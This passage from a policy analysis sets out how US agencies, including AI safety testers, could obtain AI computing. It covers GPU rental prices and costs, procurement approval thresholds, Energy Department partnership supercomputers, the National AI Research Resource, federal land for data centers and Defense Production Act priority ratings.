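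Recent offers support the higher figures. SpaceX cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips, the family that includes the B200 and B300, from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, according to 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*. SpaceX was also offering about 50,000 older H200s for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, after Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on them.

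The table shows what 10,000 chips would cost at each price, and who would have to approve the deal if the Defense Department used a prototype OTA.

| Chip | Price per hour | Cost for a year | Approval for a prototype OTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, April 2026 contract | $2.50 | $219 million | Head of the contracting activity |
| H200, delivery in early 2027 | $5.00 | $438 million | Head of the contracting activity |
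| Newest group, median posted price | $5.45 | $477 million | Head of the contracting activity |
| B200, late November 2026 | $9.52 | $834 million | Senior procurement executive, with 30 days' notice to Congress |
| B300, late November 2026 | $10.85 | $950 million | Senior procurement executive, with 30 days' notice to Congress |

The order passes the $500 million threshold at $5.71 an hour. The thresholds count options, so adding an option for a second year at the same rate would halve that figure to $2.85. Because prices in this market can move 10% in a month, an official should ask for the higher approval from the start.

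Few safety budgets come close to these amounts. CAISI's budget of $10 million a year in mid-2025 would rent about 457 H100s or 120 B200s for a year, with nothing left for staff. The Defense Department first committed roughly $2 million to each of its four AI suppliers, enough to rent 10,000 B200s for 21 hours. By contrast, $219 million would cover about five days of Anthropic's payments to SpaceX.

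A testing agency can manage with much less. FAS's cluster of 128 to 512 chips would cost about $11 million to $43 million a year at the B200 price, not counting the extra security. Renting 10,000 leading chips starts to look expensive compared with building a facility. FAS says an Energy Department supercomputing facility usually costs $400 million to $600 million to build, and the one at Oak Ridge costs $200 million to $300 million a year to run. A facility lasts for years, but the agency would have to wait for it to be built, and its chips would gradually become outdated.

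The size of each cluster also affects the price. In EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026), Musk says that clusters of about 5,000 chips or fewer are getting cheaper while some larger, tightly connected ones cost more. His company rents out computing, so he benefits from reporting strong demand, but the price cuts on small clusters fit his account. An agency supporting dozens of research teams could save money by renting several small clusters, but one training a large model would need a large, tightly connected cluster at the higher price.

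A daily price index could protect the agency from locking in a high price. On December 1, S&P Global's energy information business began publishing one for US rentals of Nvidia's H100, H200, B200 and B300 chips. A one-year contract could tie the price to that index, up to a fixed maximum, so the government would pay less if prices kept falling. But 吳 notes that cloud companies and their customers still have to adopt the index before it becomes a standard.

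### National laboratories and shared resources

The Energy Department has acquired computing by sharing it with the companies that supply it. In October 2025 it announced four supercomputers for its national laboratories. These were the plans at the time:

| Supercomputer | Laboratory | Main partners | Size | Planned timetable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge | AMD, Oracle, HPE | Part of a $1 billion public and private investment with Discovery | Early 2026 |
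| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD, HPE | Part of the same $1 billion | Delivery in 2028, open to users in 2029 |
| Equinox | Argonne | Nvidia, Oracle | 10,000 Blackwell chips | First half of 2026 |
| Solstice | Argonne | Nvidia, Oracle | 100,000 Blackwell chips | None announced |

The department called these "public-private partnerships." The term describes the business arrangement, not a legal form such as a contract, grant or OTA. Under the AMD deal, the department hosts the machines, the companies provide the equipment and capital, and both sides use the computing power. The contractors that run the national laboratories can also buy equipment through subcontracts.

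Equinox would have as many chips as the example above, and renting them at the B200 price would cost roughly $834 million a year. By sharing the machines, the department avoids paying this in cash but gives up some of the computing time. The planned wait of about six to eight months was also short for a large supercomputer. The deal depended on companies that already had chips and wanted a site with power, so an agency without a laboratory to offer would find it hard to copy.

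Another agency can still use the laboratories. FAS suggests that CAISI's parent agency use its existing relationships with them to get temporary access to classified computing while a secure cluster is being built. This would require an interagency agreement rather than an OTA. The agency would have to compete for computing time with the laboratories' nuclear weapons work and open science.

Academic researchers can apply to the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing, data and models. NSF launched it as a pilot in January 2024 with ten other federal agencies and 25 companies and nonprofits. The partners contribute resources, and successful applicants receive computing time instead of cash. IFP notes that the pilot has supported work on making AI trustworthy and reliable. It also wants the resource to host American open-source models for free.

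A federal task force proposed a much larger version in January 2023, at $2.6 billion over six years. That averages $433 million a year, enough to rent about 5,200 B200s at the November price if all of it went to chips. For a small safety team, the resource is still one of the simplest ways to get computing power, because the team doesn't have to negotiate with a supplier. It is less suitable for testing unreleased models, whose developers would want much tighter security than a shared research system provides.

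The government is also contributing land. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four sites for private AI data centers and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah in Kentucky, and Savannah River in South Carolina. It had earlier set a goal of having data centers operating on its land by the end of 2027. IFP proposes "Special Compute Zones" for clusters of at least 5 gigawatts, where the government would speed up permits and help finance power plants. In return, companies would have to meet strict security requirements.

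This exchange makes sense for the government, because fast access to power is worth more to an AI company than a small federal contract. But a company that leases the land owes the government only what the lease requires. If officials want computing time for safety research, or access for evaluators, they need to negotiate it before signing the lease, while the company still needs the site.

### Could priority ratings move the government up the queue?

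The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government attach a priority rating to an order. The supplier must normally accept the order, fill it ahead of unrated ones if it can't deliver both on time, and pass the rating on to its own suppliers. During Warp Speed, a company that made filters or bioreactor bags therefore had to put a vaccine maker's rated order ahead of unrated ones when it couldn't fill both on time. Ratings did not increase the supply of these goods, and vaccine makers with equal ratings could still compete for them. Rated orders also sometimes delayed treatment for other patients. In December 2020, Horizon Therapeutics warned of a shortage of Tepezza, its drug for thyroid eye disease, because rated vaccine orders had taken its production slots at a factory run by Catalent.

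The government could probably use a rating to get 10,000 chips sooner. Nvidia, an American company, sells millions of AI chips a year, so it could fill such an order without much disruption. The government can't give orders to the factories in Taiwan that make most of those chips, but it could require Nvidia to send the government some of the chips it receives. Officials would have to show that the order served national defense, which the act defines broadly enough to include energy and critical infrastructure. This would be easier to show for a military cluster than for a university research program. Officials would also need to check that the powers were still in force, since Congress renews most of them for only a few years at a time.

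Chips need electricity, so IFP suggests using ratings for gas turbines, transformers and other scarce equipment. These might save more time than a rating on the chips, but utilities need the same equipment to repair and expand the grid. Giving an AI data center priority could delay power for homes and hospitals. A cluster of a few hundred chips wouldn't need that priority, because it can run on an existing building's power supply.
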